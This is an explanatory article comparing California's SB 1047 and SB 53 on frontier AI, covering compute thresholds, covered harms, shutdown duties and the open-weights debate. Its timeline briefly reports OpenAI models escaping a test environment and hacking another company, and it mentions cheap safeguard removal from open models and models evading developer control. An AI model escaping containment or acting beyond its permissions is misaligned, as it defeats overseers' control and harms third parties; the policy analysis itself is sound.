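# California's frontier AI bills: from the veto of SB 1047 to SB 53 and after

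## The two bills, their dates and the terms needed to compare them

Senate Bill 1047 and Senate Bill 53 were California bills to regulate the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence systems. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, authored both. SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have made those companies take precautions against catastrophe before training or releasing a model, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them if they failed to. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers largely the same companies. It mainly requires them to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Newsom signed it on 29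 September 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026.

### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. *What is California's AI safety law?*, published by Brookings, describes frontier models as large systems that learn from vast datasets and serve many applications. Examples include the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. "Most capable of its time" is too vague for a statute, because a company has to know whether the law applies to it and a court has to be able to check. Both bills therefore set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model.

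An AI model of this kind consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, a computer runs text or other data through the model and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the outputs. Each adjustment takes many additions and multiplications, and training compute is the total number of these operations.

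The threshold in both bills is 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum every second, they would need about 400 million years to reach it. The first bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "computing cluster" as a set of networked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. The smallest such cluster, running at full capacity, would reach the threshold in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days. Real clusters never run at their theoretical maximum, so a training run would take longer. The bill applied to a newly trained model only if the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices.

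According to Brookings, 10^26 matches the figure in a 2023 federal executive order on AI and is ten times the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Developers now commonly train a finished model further, for example by rewarding it for correct answers (reinforcement learning) or by adapting it with additional data (fine-tuning). The second bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), counts this later training toward the total along with the original run.

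Although the concern is what a model can do, the bills count operations mainly because a company knows roughly how much computing it will use before training, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model will be capable of until it exists. SB 53 directs the state officials who review its definitions to favor ones that a developer can apply before training begins, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first two standards well but the third less well, because the company itself holds the records of its training runs.

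The amount of computation used to train a model is only a proxy for danger. A model below the threshold may be good at something harmful, and engineers keep finding ways to achieve the same ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes worse at identifying frontier models. Both bills allowed for this. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to reset the threshold by regulation, starting by 2027. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

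### Why a state law matters

California's rules for a technology sold worldwide matter partly because so much of the industry is in the state. The governor's office, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), put 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies there. That figure overstates California's role a little, or at least measures the wrong thing, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. But Brookings names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft among the companies SB 53 covers, and most of them have their headquarters in California.

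Brookings also expects the law to work as a national standard in practice, because a company is unlikely to keep one set of safety practices for California and another for everywhere else. It compares the law with the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's data-protection law. The argument seems stronger for AI than for privacy, because a website can show Californians a different notice, while a developer trains a model once and sells much the same model in every state.

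The other reason is that Congress had passed no general law on AI. It was deadlocked when Newsom signed SB 53, and a year later the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) still cited "inaction by Congress" as a ground for the state to act. Congress could override state AI laws at any time by passing a federal one, which lawyers call preemption, and SB 1047 included a clause acknowledging this.

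When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he disagreed with its supporters about what the state should require, not about whether California should regulate. He wrote that a "California-only approach" might be appropriate, especially if Congress did nothing (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*).

### How a California bill becomes law

California's legislature has two chambers, a Senate of 40 members and an Assembly of 80. "SB" marks a bill that began in the Senate. Numbering restarts with each two-year session, which is why SB 53, the later bill, has the lower number.

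The California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process* sets out the steps a bill goes through. A legislator introduces the bill, and the chamber's rules committee assigns it to a committee that specializes in its subject. A bill that costs public money also goes to a fiscal committee. Committees hear testimony for and against the bill, and they can amend it, shelve it or vote it down. If the bill passes its committees, the whole chamber votes on it, and an ordinary bill needs 21 votes in the Senate or 41 in the Assembly. The other chamber then repeats the procedure. If the second chamber amends the bill, the first must agree to the changes before the bill goes to the governor.

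Much of the bargaining takes place through those amendments, which can change a bill considerably. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page for the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* shows that Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024 and that the Senate first passed it on 21 May. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August, all after that vote. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day. Criticism or praise from spring 2024 may therefore concern a provision that was gone by August.

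The governor can then sign the bill, let it become law unsigned, or veto it. The legislature can override a veto within 60 days by a two-thirds vote in each chamber (27 senators and 54 Assembly members), but it almost never does, and the last override was in 1979. The news organization CalMatters (2024) found that 170 of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed that year had passed both chambers by more than two-thirds, which would have been enough to override the vetoes if members had voted the same way again.

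Political scientists gave CalMatters two explanations for why legislators don't override vetoes. Dan Schnur said that a governor who has been overridden tends to retaliate by vetoing more bills, especially those of members who voted for the override. Thad Kousser suggested that legislators are sometimes glad to let the governor kill a bill they would rather not vote against themselves. On 28 September, the day before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom vetoed Wiener's bill to license the companies that negotiate drug prices for insurers. It had passed the Assembly 70–0 and the Senate 38–2, but Wiener did not call for an override, saying that in the Capitol "veto overrides just don't happen."

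FastDemocracy records 48 Assembly votes for SB 1047, six fewer than an override requires. Even without the custom, its supporters would have had to win over members who had not voted for the bill the first time.

In practice, a California governor's veto is final, and a legislator whose bill is vetoed has to come back with one the governor will sign. Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. According to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*, the Senate passed it on 28 May and the Assembly on 12 September. Like most new California laws, it took effect on 1 January of the following year.

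### Four regulatory tools

Most of the disagreement over the two bills comes down to which of four regulatory tools the state should use, and how heavily.

Pre-release duties require a developer to take precautions before it trains a model or offers it to the public, such as protecting the model from theft or testing it for dangerous abilities. These duties can prevent harm if someone knows in advance which precautions work.

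In an outside audit, a body independent of the developer checks whether the company complies with the law or its own safety plan. Its value depends on what the auditor can see and who pays for the audit.

Liability for harm lets a court make a developer pay when its model causes damage. The developer chooses its own precautions but has to guess which ones a judge or jury will later consider enough.

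A disclosure rule requires a developer to publish information or report it to the state. It mostly doesn't restrict the company's conduct, and relies on officials, customers, journalists and the company's employees to react to what they learn.

SB 1047 combined all four. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a means of shutting the model down. It would also have had to publish an edited version of the plan and hire an auditor every year, and the attorney general could have sued it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the shutdown requirement, the duties before training and the annual audits among the provisions missing from SB 53 when it passed. What remained was mostly disclosure. California Assembly committee staff, analyzing SB 53 while it was still before the legislature, called it a "light-touch approach" and noted that it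 set no particular standards for the companies' safety plans.

The tools overlap somewhat. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and comply with them. The state can therefore hold a company to its published plan, although the company decides most of what the plan contains. Calling SB 53 purely a transparency law can obscure this duty, which affects how much the law can do.

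### Timeline

- **7 February 2024:** Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- **28–29 August 2024:** The Assembly and then the Senate give SB 1047 their final approval.
- **29 September 2024:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **June 2025:** A group of experts convened by Newsom publishes its report on frontier AI policy.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI discloses that models it was testing escaped their test environment and hacked another company, as reported by ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026).
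- **18 September 2026:** Newsom signs Executive Order N-9-26, which revives parts of the vetoed bill, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.
- **18 November 2026:** The state releases recommendations for mandatory safety standards and emergency shutdown powers, announced by the Governor of California in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

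## Which developers and which harms each bill covered

Both bills use the 10^26 threshold, but their other conditions differ enough that one could cover a company the other doesn't. They also differ in which catastrophes a company has to guard against.

### SB 1047: compute and cost

SB 1047, archived as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), treated a model above the compute threshold as a "covered model" only if the computing also cost more than $100 million. The developer estimated that cost using the average market price of rented computing when training began, so a company that owned its chips could not avoid coverage by citing its own lower costs.

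The compute and cost thresholds coincide when 10^18 operations cost one dollar. If computing is cheaper than that, a model can pass 10^26 operations and still cost too little to be covered. At 50 cents per 10^18 operations, for example, it would need 2 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million. The smallest model covered by the bill would thus have grown as computing became cheaper. The state agency that was to reset the compute threshold could not have changed the $100 million threshold, which would have risen only with inflation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* responded to claims that the bill threatened small firms by stressing that a developer spending less than $100 million on a model had almost nothing to comply with, and that only a new law could change that threshold.

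A separate test applied to companies that adapt an existing model. Fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model if the fine-tuning alone used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The company that did the fine-tuning then became a developer with the full set of duties. A copy with less fine-tuning was presumably meant to count as a "covered model derivative", and the original developer also had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not cause catastrophic harm. But the clause on derivatives was poorly drafted. Read literally, it covered only fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million, which would have left out cheap modifications, including those that strip a model's safeguards.

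### SB 53: compute and revenue

SB 53 has no cost condition. Its text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies the compute threshold only to "foundation models", which are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. SB 1047 had no such requirement, so it could have covered a very large model built only to design proteins. SB 53 does not cover such a model, however much computing went into it.

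Under SB 53, anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it, so a large technology company cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. Money from investors does not count as revenue, so a startup can raise billions of dollars and stay below the threshold.

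A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must still publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering details such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, Cal OES, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The whistleblower protections also apply regardless of revenue, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication. The statute requires every frontier developer to report incidents, though *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes this as a duty of large developers only.

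Only large frontier developers have to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it, summarize their risk assessments in their model reports, and regularly send Cal OES summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law encourages but does not require frontier developers of any size to report incidents with models trained using fewer than 10^26 operations.

### Four developers under both tests

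The companies in this example are invented, and the costs assume that 10^18 operations cost one dollar.

| Developer | Compute used | Cost | Annual revenue | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant laboratory | 4 × 10^26 | $400 million | $10 billion | Covered | Covered, all duties |
| Well-funded startup | 1.5 × 10^26 | $150 million | $20 million | Covered | Covered, lighter duties |
| Company fine-tuning an open model | 4 × 10^25 | $40 million | $2 billion | Covered | Not covered |
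| Foreign laboratory with a cheap, capable model | 5 × 10^24 | $5 million | $600 million | Not covered | Not covered |

The giant laboratory meets every condition. Its model took slightly less computation to train than xAI's Grok-3, which the research group Epoch AI estimates required 4.6 × 10^26 operations.

SB 1047 would have treated the startup and the giant alike because its coverage depended on what a company spent on a model, regardless of the company's revenue. Under SB 53, the startup has only the lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million. If the giant bought the startup, the remaining duties would apply under the affiliate rule. If the price of computing fell to 50 cents per 10^18 operations, the startup's model would cost $75 million, too little for SB 1047 to cover it, but the startup's position under SB 53 would not change.

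The third company starts from an open model, one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download and modify. Suppose the original training took 2 × 10^26 operations. The company's own 4 × 10^25 operations and $40 million meet both parts of SB 1047's fine-tuning test. Under SB 53, the finished model's total of 2.4 × 10^26 operations exceeds the threshold for a frontier model. But the company is not a frontier developer, because that definition counts only the computing that the company itself has used or intends to use, and 4 × 10^25 operations is too little. SB 1047's fine-tuning test also applied only if the original model was a covered model. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was too small to be one, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations by Epoch AI's estimate, so the test did not extend to models built on it.

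Neither bill covers the foreign laboratory, because its model was trained with a twentieth of the threshold computing power. Both bills define a developer without regard to where the company is based, and the laboratory's revenue doesn't matter when its model is below the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek was a real example when SB 53 became law. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted that its latest models fell below the threshold. Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found those models far more vulnerable to hijacking and to prompts that bypass their safeguards than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

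### Critical harm and catastrophic risk

SB 1047's duties concerned "critical harm", which a covered model or a derivative had to cause or "materially enable". The bill listed four kinds:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
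- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, if its conduct would be a serious enough crime for a human (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill's definitions did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties". The fourth item was also open-ended, so a developer could not have known in advance every harm the law would cover.

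SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on, use of or release of a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help in creating or releasing one of the same four types of weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold for deaths and injuries at more than 100 people, according to California Assembly committee staff in July 2025.

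Suppose criminals use step-by-step instructions from a model to shut down part of the power grid, causing $700 million in damage. That is a critical harm under SB 1047. It falls outside SB 53's definition for two reasons: the damage is below $1 billion, and people directed the attack. Even if the damage were $2 billion, it would probably fall outside because people directed it. This is a large gap, since criminals who use a model as a skilled assistant are among the most obvious dangers. A long campaign of smaller attacks might also fall outside the definition, because SB 53 counts the damage from a single incident, whereas SB 1047 expressly included a "series of cyberattacks".

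SB 53 is broader in other respects. It covers cyberattacks whether or not they hit critical infrastructure. It also covers loss of control without any conduct resembling a crime, whereas SB 1047 would have covered loss of control only if it fit the third item or the catch-all in its list of harms.

Both bills exclude harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere, but they differ on which sources count. SB 1047 counted any source other than a covered model, including a smaller AI model, if an ordinary person could reasonably get the information there. SB 53 doesn't count foundation models of any size.

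### How many models pass the threshold

Few models had passed 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025 that outside analysts estimated only a few were above the threshold, including recent models from OpenAI and xAI. Epoch AI's list of large models, which runs to about mid-2025, gives estimates above 10^26 for only two, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI labels its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 speculative, and the likely range extends below the threshold.

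The best available figures for 2026 are projections. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with a range of roughly 10 to 80 depending on investment and how many companies compete at the top. The number of developers is much smaller because each can train several such models. Brookings says SB 53 covers "a handful" of companies.

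The projection covers only publicly known models, while SB 53 also applies to models that a company is still training or uses only internally. The projection also counts a model and its later versions as one, although SB 53 requires a new report for a substantially modified version.

A precise count is difficult, and outsiders often cannot tell whether the law applies to a particular model, because developers seldom publish how much computing they used. The reports SB 53 requires with each new model need not include the figure. Where a company gives too little information, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's scores on standard tests, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. Its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 operations, so if that estimate is too low by the average factor, the model is over the law's threshold.

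The middle projection rises to more than 200 models by the start of 2030. It assumes the computing used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year, or about tenfold in 18 months. At that rate, a threshold fixed at 10^26 soon also covers models well behind the frontier.

### Whether size is a good proxy for danger

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom (2024) objected to regulating models by size at all. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

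The complaint about the settings where a model is used is the weaker of the two, at least for the harms in SB 1047. A general-purpose model that can help someone make a biological weapon has that ability whether a company sells it as a tutor or as a customer service agent. The developer cannot know every use in advance, so it makes sense to look at the model itself.

The case for a size threshold is that new abilities, including dangerous ones, tend to appear first in the largest models, and that a threshold spares small firms. The second point is clearly true of both bills, except for startups rich enough to train a frontier model. The evidence for the first is indirect. Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more of it score better on standard tests. The relationship is close enough that Epoch AI can estimate compute from scores with the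 accuracy described above. A model that is better at biology and programming in general will probably also be better at their harmful uses, although test scores don't measure danger.

The relationship between training compute and ability holds best among models of the same generation, and it weakens as methods improve. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months, with each doubling halving the compute needed for the same ability. At that pace, an ability that took 10^26 operations at the time of the veto would take about 3 × 10^25 by the end of 2026 and 10^25 by early 2029. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. This finding is about prices rather than training compute, but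 it also suggests that abilities don't stay expensive for long.

SB 53 counts training done after the original run toward a model's total compute, but not the computing the model uses while answering. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 improve their results by working through a problem at length before they reply, so two models with the same training compute can differ a good deal in what they can do. Epoch AI did not use test scores to estimate these models' training compute because the usual relationship between scores and compute might not hold.

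Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a November 2026 experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. The result means that serious hacking ability is no longer confined to a few companies' most expensive products. It does not prove Newsom's point about small models, because GLM 5.3 may have taken more than 10^26 operations to train.

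A compute threshold seems reasonably good at covering the first models with a dangerous ability, but poor at covering the cheaper models that later acquire it. This weakness matters more in a law meant to prevent catastrophe, as SB 1047 was, than in one meant mainly to inform the state about what is coming. Supporters of SB 1047 could fairly answer that safeguards on the first dangerous models still gain time, even if cheaper ones follow a year or two later.

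Newsom signed SB 53 even though it kept the threshold he had criticized. In the law's findings, the legislature accepted part of his argument. It wrote that the law is meant to track "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and acknowledged that those companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definitions are due by 1 January 2027. In November 2026, the governor released broader proposals, under which the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies.

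## What SB 1047 required before a model was trained or released

SB 1047's duties began before the developer of a covered model had a model to test, and they lasted as long as the model stayed in use. The bill did not require the developer to get the state's permission at any stage. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Senator Wiener contrasted this with licensing, which would require a government body to approve an advanced model beforehand. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, had recommended licensing to Congress. SB 1047 instead let the developer judge its own model and gave auditors and the attorney general ways to check that judgment.

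### Before training

The final text of SB 1047 first required a developer to protect the model against intruders. The protections had to suit the risk, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for skilled, well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services. Most of the other safeguards depended on these protections, because a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's restrictions.

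The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant promptly stopping the model's training and every copy under the developer's control.

It then had to write a safety and security protocol, a plan that included:

- protections that, if the company carried them out, would meet its duty of reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
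- a procedure for testing whether the model, or a modified copy of it, posed such a risk;
- the conditions under which the company would carry out a full shutdown;
- the procedure for changing the plan itself.

Reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law, means taking the precautions a sensible person would take in the same position. The bill required the plan to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it, but did not prescribe particular tests or security measures.

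The developer had to follow the plan as written, put senior staff in charge of compliance and review the plan every year. It also had to publish a copy, with redactions only where needed to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The attorney general could ask for the full version. If a company promised in its plan that outside biologists would test the model before release, skipping that test would have broken the law, but the company could have been fined only if there was actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Following the plan did not guarantee compliance, because a separate clause required the developer to take reasonable care to adopt any other appropriate measures.

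### Before use or release

Developers would have had to meet a second set of duties before releasing the model or using it for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. These duties would have applied even if a company only wanted its own engineers to write software with the model.

The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep the records until five years after the model went out of use. It also had to take reasonable care to add suitable safeguards, and to make sure investigators could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm they caused, back to the model.

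The bill then banned developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. An earlier draft had told developers to "refrain" from releasing such a model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) raised the concern that this arguably required a company only to try its best, and the committee's amendments made the ban explicit.

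The ban still allowed a company to sell a model with a dangerous ability if its safeguards reduced the risk to a reasonable level. The company made that judgment first, and the attorney general could challenge it in court.

### After release

The developer had to reassess its safeguards every year and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. It also had to submit a statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, within 30 days of first using or releasing the model and every year after that. The statement had to cover the harms the model might cause and the risk that the developer's protocol would fail to prevent them even if it was followed.

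From 1 January 2026, the developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have seen the unredacted documents, checked compliance with all the duties described so far and listed any violations. The developer would then have had to publish the auditor's report, with redactions allowed on the same grounds as for the protocol.

The developer would have chosen its own auditor, which is an obvious weakness. A state agency's binding rules on auditors' independence were not due until 1 January 2027, so for the first year auditors would have relied on "best practices", and the field had few of these.

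The June draft would have required developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. The final bill required audits from 2026 but did not make them a condition of release.

### Computing clusters, the Board and CalCompute

The bill also regulated companies that rent out large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record who the customer was, how it paid and why it wanted the computing power, and assess whether it intended to train such a model. Banks follow similar "know your customer" rules. The operator had to repeat the checks for returning customers, keep its records for seven years and be able to cut off a customer's computing power.

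These rules could have exposed a developer that secretly trained a covered model on rented computers. But the operator of those computers would have had to show its records only when the attorney general requested them, and the attorney general would have needed a reason to ask.

A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the state's work under the bill. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation. These were one member from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, critical infrastructure security, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed the other two members. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, so an employee with shares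 in a leading AI laboratory could not have filled the industry seat.

The board would have approved the Government Operations Agency's compute thresholds, auditing rules and safety guidance, but it would not have reviewed individual models. Earlier drafts had also created a larger body, the Frontier Model Division, to receive companies' reports and oversee the law. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that Wiener removed the division in August after complaints about excessive bureaucracy. Wiener kept the board and moved the division's three most important tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency.

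The last part of the bill concerned CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to give researchers and startups access to computing power they could not afford. The bill provided only for a 14-member consortium to design the cluster, preferably within the University of California, and report to the legislature by the start of 2026. This work depended on funding in a later budget.

### What a full shutdown reached

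The final text defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, the operation of a covered model "controlled by a developer", and the operation of all derivatives the developer controlled.

Suppose a company runs a model on its own and rented servers, sells access through an app, and publishes the weights, and a university runs a downloaded copy on its own machines. In a full shutdown, the company would have had to stop any remaining training and switch off the model, along with any fine-tuned versions it ran, on all the servers it used. The app's customers would have lost service, which is why the bill required the company to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The university's copy would have kept running, because the duty did not cover copies of released weights that other people use. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* reads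 the definition the same way, treating those copies as outside the developer's control.

Under SB 1047's rules for computing clusters, if a business ran a downloaded model on a rented cluster powerful enough to train a covered model, the cluster's operator had to be able to cut the business off. The model's developer had no role in this.

The bill required developers to be able to shut down their models but mostly let them decide when to do so, under conditions they had to set out in their protocols. It gave no state official direct control over a shutdown. Calvin notes that the August amendments removed shutdown and deletion from the bill's express list of court remedies, although a judge could still have issued an injunction.

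The definition changed several times in 2024, and so did the amount of fine-tuning that made someone else responsible for a model. The first row of this table comes from the bill as Wiener introduced it, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024).

| Version | What a full shutdown had to stop | Fine-tuning that moved responsibility to the fine-tuner |
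|---|---|---|
| 7 February | The model, with all copies and derivatives, on machines in the custody, control or possession of "a person" | No amount |
| 5 June | The same, on machines held by the original developer or a cluster operator, except copies under standard, non-negotiated licenses | More than 25% of the original training compute |
| 20 June | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives the developer controlled | At least 3 × 10^25 operations |
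| Final, August | Training, plus the model and derivatives where the developer controlled them | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million |

### The open-weights objection

The most prominent objection to these duties was that they would end the open release of powerful models. Fortune (2024) listed three well-known AI researchers among the bill's critics: Andrew Ng, founder of the research group Google Brain; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; and Yann LeCun, chief scientist at Meta, which published the Llama models.

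Li (2024) argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* that the bill required a "kill switch" in every model above the threshold. She wrote that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might delete, and that students would lose access to the models they learn from. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, made a similar argument the next day in a letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

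The objection had some basis in the early drafts. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) maintains that versions before June unambiguously limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, but the February wording referred to machines held by "a person", which, read literally, could mean anyone who had downloaded a copy.

The June amendment was clearer about derivatives, but it left "a covered model" without any such limit, and Brookings accepts that this could have caused confusion. Li published her article on 6 August, while that wording was still in the bill. Five days later, Wiener told Lofgren that the bill was "clear" that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. That was certainly his intention, but the text only became clear with the final amendments. Because of those amendments, the kill-switch objection fails against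 the bill that passed.

The ban on release would have been harder to satisfy for companies that publish their models' weights. Suppose two companies train equally capable models, and each finds that its model, with the safeguards removed, can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. One company offers the model only through its own servers, where it can block suspicious requests and close accounts, so it could plausibly argue that the remaining risk is reasonable. The other wants to publish the weights. Brookings reports that determined people could strip the safeguards from the best open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and nobody can recall a published model. The second company would have found it very hard to defend the release. It might have had to keep the ability out of the model, for instance by leaving the relevant material out of the training data.

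The final bill therefore placed a heavier burden on open models than on closed ones, at least once a model had a dangerous ability. Bengio (2024), a Turing Award winner and one of the most prominent researchers to back the bill, conceded this in *Yoshua Bengio*. He wrote that compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those available at the time. He thought this was right because a developer who has released a model "can never go back".

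The final bill's ban on releasing a model depended on the risk of critical harm, which excluded harm from publicly available information. A developer could therefore still publish a very large model that added little to what people could already do. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, opponents accepted that the bill banned no existing open model, but they overstated its effect by calling it a gradual "phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier. The bill's effect on open models would have depended on how soon frontier models acquired dangerous abilities.

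The final text also kept the original developer's responsibility for derivatives of its model. In June, the Assembly committee's staff had doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of models that others had fine-tuned. They cited a leaked and possibly unreliable report that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and OpenAI's guidance that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. On those figures, someone can alter a model with about one 65-millionth of the data used to train it. The bill set the fine-tuning threshold at nearly a third of the minimum compute for a covered model, so the original developer would have remained responsible for almost every modified version.

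In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that companies that release their code openly cannot realistically track what others do to it. The bill did not require them to track these changes, but they had to anticipate them when testing. That is more manageable, since a company can fine-tune its own model to remove the safeguards before release and see what the model then does. However, it cannot foresee every method that others will invent later.

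Ng relied less on the shutdown duty in TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), published the day after the Assembly passed the bill. He argued that the cost of lawyers and paperwork would discourage companies from releasing open models, which academics need for safety research. The bill put no duties on people who only downloaded a model or fine-tuned one for less than $10 million, so any loss to universities and startups would have come indirectly, through large companies publishing less. As evidence that they might, Lofgren cited Meta's decision in July 2024 to withhold some advanced models from Europe because of the rules there. That example makes the fear credible, but one company's reaction to different laws can't show how large the effect would have been.

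Brookings adds that existing law already requires developers to take reasonable care, so the bill mattered to open models only where it went further. This seems right about lawsuits after an accident, but it understates the change, because negligence law normally applies only after someone has been hurt, whereas SB 1047 prohibited the release itself.

### Whether anyone knew how to test for these risks

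Lofgren's other main objection was that AI safety research was still "in its infancy" and that developers had no standardized tests for confirming that a system might cause a critical harm. In a later letter to the Assembly's speaker, members of Congress called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge".

The critics were largely right that a developer has difficulty discovering everything a model can do. Brookings agreed, though it defended the bill against several other criticisms. A test may miss an ability because the tester asked in the wrong way, and a user may find it a month later.

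Early drafts relied heavily on this weak science. Under the February text, a developer could avoid most of the duties by making a "positive safety determination", which required it to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability. The developer was supposed to attempt this before training. The California Chamber of Commerce called a later version of the exemption a "catch-22", because nobody can test a model that does not exist. The Chamber overstated the problem when it claimed that this prevented companies from training frontier models at all, since a developer that could not claim the exemption could still have trained its model under the bill's other duties. But the exemption made little sense, and the Assembly committee removed it in June.

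Two changes in August also eased the testing requirements. Developers had needed to specify their tests before training, but the final bill let them work out the details later, as long as they recorded them before release. The bill also replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks. According to Brookings, critics had often described the older standard as a duty to "prove" or "guarantee" safety, although the draft expressly said it did not mean full or even practical certainty.

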